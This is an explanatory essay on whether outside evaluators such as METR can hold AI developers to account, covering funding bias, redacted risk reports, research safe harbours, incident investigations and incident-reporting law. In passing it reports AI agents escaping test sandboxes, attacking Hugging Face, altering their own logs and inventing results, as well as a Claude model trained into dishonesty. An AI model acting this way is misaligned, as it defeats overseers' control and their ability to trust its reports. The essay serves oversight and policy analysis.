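In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that work such as METR's is no real check on a developer, because METR has few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

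According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR appears to meet those conditions, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work.

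The record is less bleak than Gyges suggests. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and published its finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR can evidently disagree with Anthropic in public, but Gyges is right that it has no authority to make Anthropic act on the disagreement.

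Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, has doubts about auditing AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that an audit needs clear claims and agreed methods, and that research on losing control of AI has neither yet. An auditor can confirm that a company followed a procedure, but if nobody knows whether the procedure detects the danger, the evidence has to be public so that other researchers can dispute how to interpret it. Six weeks later, METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of a report.

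### Does an interest change the results?

The best evidence that a study's conclusions vary with who funds it comes from medicine. In a Cochrane review of drug and device studies, Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as the rest (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51). Differences in the quality of the studies' methods, as measured by standard checks, did not explain the gap.

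Selective publication is one likely cause. Erick Turner and colleagues measured it for antidepressants in 2008, using the US drug regulator's list of 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and three were published as failures. Someone who read only the journals would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the regulator considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

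These numbers do not apply to AI, where companies do not submit every experiment to a regulator and can sometimes benefit from a bad result. The method would apply if anyone had a list of the behaviour studies that developers had started. Without one, outsiders can verify every published study and still not know how well those studies represent all the ones that were started.

There are documented cases of AI companies trying to influence or suppress research. In 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a review of papers on sensitive topics and had asked authors in at least three cases not to present its technology negatively, including one request to "strike a positive tone". In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and, according to one employee, had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look hostile. A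 person close to the company disputed that it blocks research on security flaws. The AI Disclosures Project cites Facebook, which withheld internal findings about how its algorithms affected users.

These accounts rely largely on leaks and unnamed staff, and none concerns experiments with agents. They show that it happens, not how often.

METR's access to Anthropic revealed a subtler case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two was plausible. From the private report, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

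The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. Outsiders with only the public version could not have noticed these omissions. The same could happen with a chapter on agents' behaviour, and one of the few safeguards is an evaluator who reads both versions.

Developers also publish results that embarrass them. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its staff had let a test continue after an alert, though some of this would have been hard to hide because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Anthropic's statement that its own business training had contributed to dishonesty in a Claude model is stronger evidence that developers disclose willingly, because no outsider could have established it. These examples do not show what share of their damaging results developers publish.

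### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour

Researchers without an agreement have to follow the same terms as other customers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. OpenAI prohibited national security work without its approval, and Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to apply for it. Anthropic prohibited most systems that infer people's emotions. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek restricted using a model to impersonate a human.

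The last restriction could affect persuasion research, where participants often must not know whether they are talking to a person or a machine. Anthropic also prohibited products that use manipulation or deception to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. Read strictly, this rule might cover the field experiment in which a chatbot running partly on Claude covertly argued against users' views. Anthropic's own trial with analysts also gave an agent a hidden preference, but the company does not need its own permission to run such a trial.

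Davidson and colleagues read the terms but did not interview researchers who had broken them or dropped a project. Vague rules can discourage research even if no company enforces them, but the study cannot show how much. It proposes a standard addition to the terms that would allow genuine research with ethical oversight.

A related proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some protection of this kind. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection, and that companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. Five of the brief's six authors also worked on the 2025 transparency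 index, so the brief and the index are not independent criticisms of the industry.

Under a safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers (the legal part) or close their accounts (the technical part). Neither part would have switched off the safety filter that blocked some of Wang and colleagues' replications. A developer has to give approved researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards to prevent such blocks.

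Developers have good reason to limit access. A request to break a model's safeguards looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, and a blanket exemption would help both. Vetting researchers before giving them wider access would reduce the risk, but it would also let developers choose who scrutinizes their models.

Privacy justifies withholding customers' conversations, but not withholding every statistic about them. The AI Disclosures Project proposes graded access, in which public researchers get limited samples, approved auditors can run broader searches, and regulators can see the most detail. The proposal would also give some legal protection to companies that share data in good faith.

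Redactions made to protect trade secrets are the hardest to assess, because outsiders cannot tell whether the missing passage would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the company. A third party could read the passage and decide whether the redaction is justified, as a judge does with confidential documents. The company could also publish the passage later, since details of how it trains its models may lose their commercial value within a year or two.

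### Investigations after an incident

These arrangements are hardest to apply to incidents, because the company under investigation holds nearly all the evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every case in which an agent seriously violates its developer's or user's intentions, and wants independent researchers to lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. METR had by then documented 44 cases, including escapes from test environments and invented results.

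Investigators would need to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with classifiers, for example to count how often the model had done something similar during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining would be the strongest and most expensive test of a developer's explanation.

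OpenAI's terms for the August investigation allowed interviews and transcripts but excluded the training. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests a narrower first report to establish the basic facts. The August report fits that description, but no one has announced a full investigation to follow.

Some critics want a public body that can demand documents and testimony, like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The NTSB also decides what to investigate and publish. It does not regulate airlines, and courts cannot use its final reports in lawsuits for damages. These limits are meant to encourage people to talk openly about mistakes.

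An air-accident board takes control of the wreckage before the manufacturer can alter it. A similar body for AI could also secure evidence early, but it would need the power to make a company preserve a model, its logs and its training records. OpenAI says that it shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, four days before it agreed terms with the outside investigators.

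Even with compulsory powers, an AI board would depend on developers' engineers, just as the NTSB relies on manufacturers to help establish the facts because they know their aircraft best. The NTSB excludes manufacturers from the analysis. The AI board would also need a threshold for opening a case, since agents misbehave much more often than airliners crash and most cases do little harm. A threshold based only on the damage done would exclude near misses, which often reveal a cause before anyone gets hurt.

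### What the law requires

In the United States, frontier developers mostly decide for themselves what to tell the public about an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this requirement did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the law applies only to death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

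The law as enacted also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests applies to this category, but only if the test was designed to bring out such deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, and some of the July agents altered their own logs, so OpenAI arguably had to report the attack. But a regulator would have to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and neither is obvious.

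The law keeps individual reports to the state confidential, but the state is to publish anonymous totals each year from 2027. As with other such counts, the totals will depend on how carefully developers look for incidents.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. As later amended, it closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and its code of practice sets out how they can comply.

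| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| Deadline for a first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | State financial regulator | EU AI Office |
| Outside evaluation | Developer must describe any, but need not arrange it | Similar to California | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions |

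The EU gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, the category closest to the July attack. The code also goes furthest on outside testing. Developers that sign it agree to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or they cannot find anyone suitable. They also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test in good faith within certain limits. This protection is close to the safe harbour that US researchers have asked for.

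California's SB 53 leaves the details of safety testing largely to the developer, which has to publish a framework and keep to it. This encourages cautious drafting, because a company that promises less has fewer ways to break the law. Not For Private Gain compares OpenAI's SB 53 framework with the company's older internal policy. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, but the new framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

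No US law gives outside investigators the access that METR wants. The closest equivalent is in the EU, where since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and fine a developer that refuses access. These powers apply to models on the European market. OpenAI never released the research model that most of the July attackers used, so the Commission probably could not have demanded access to it.
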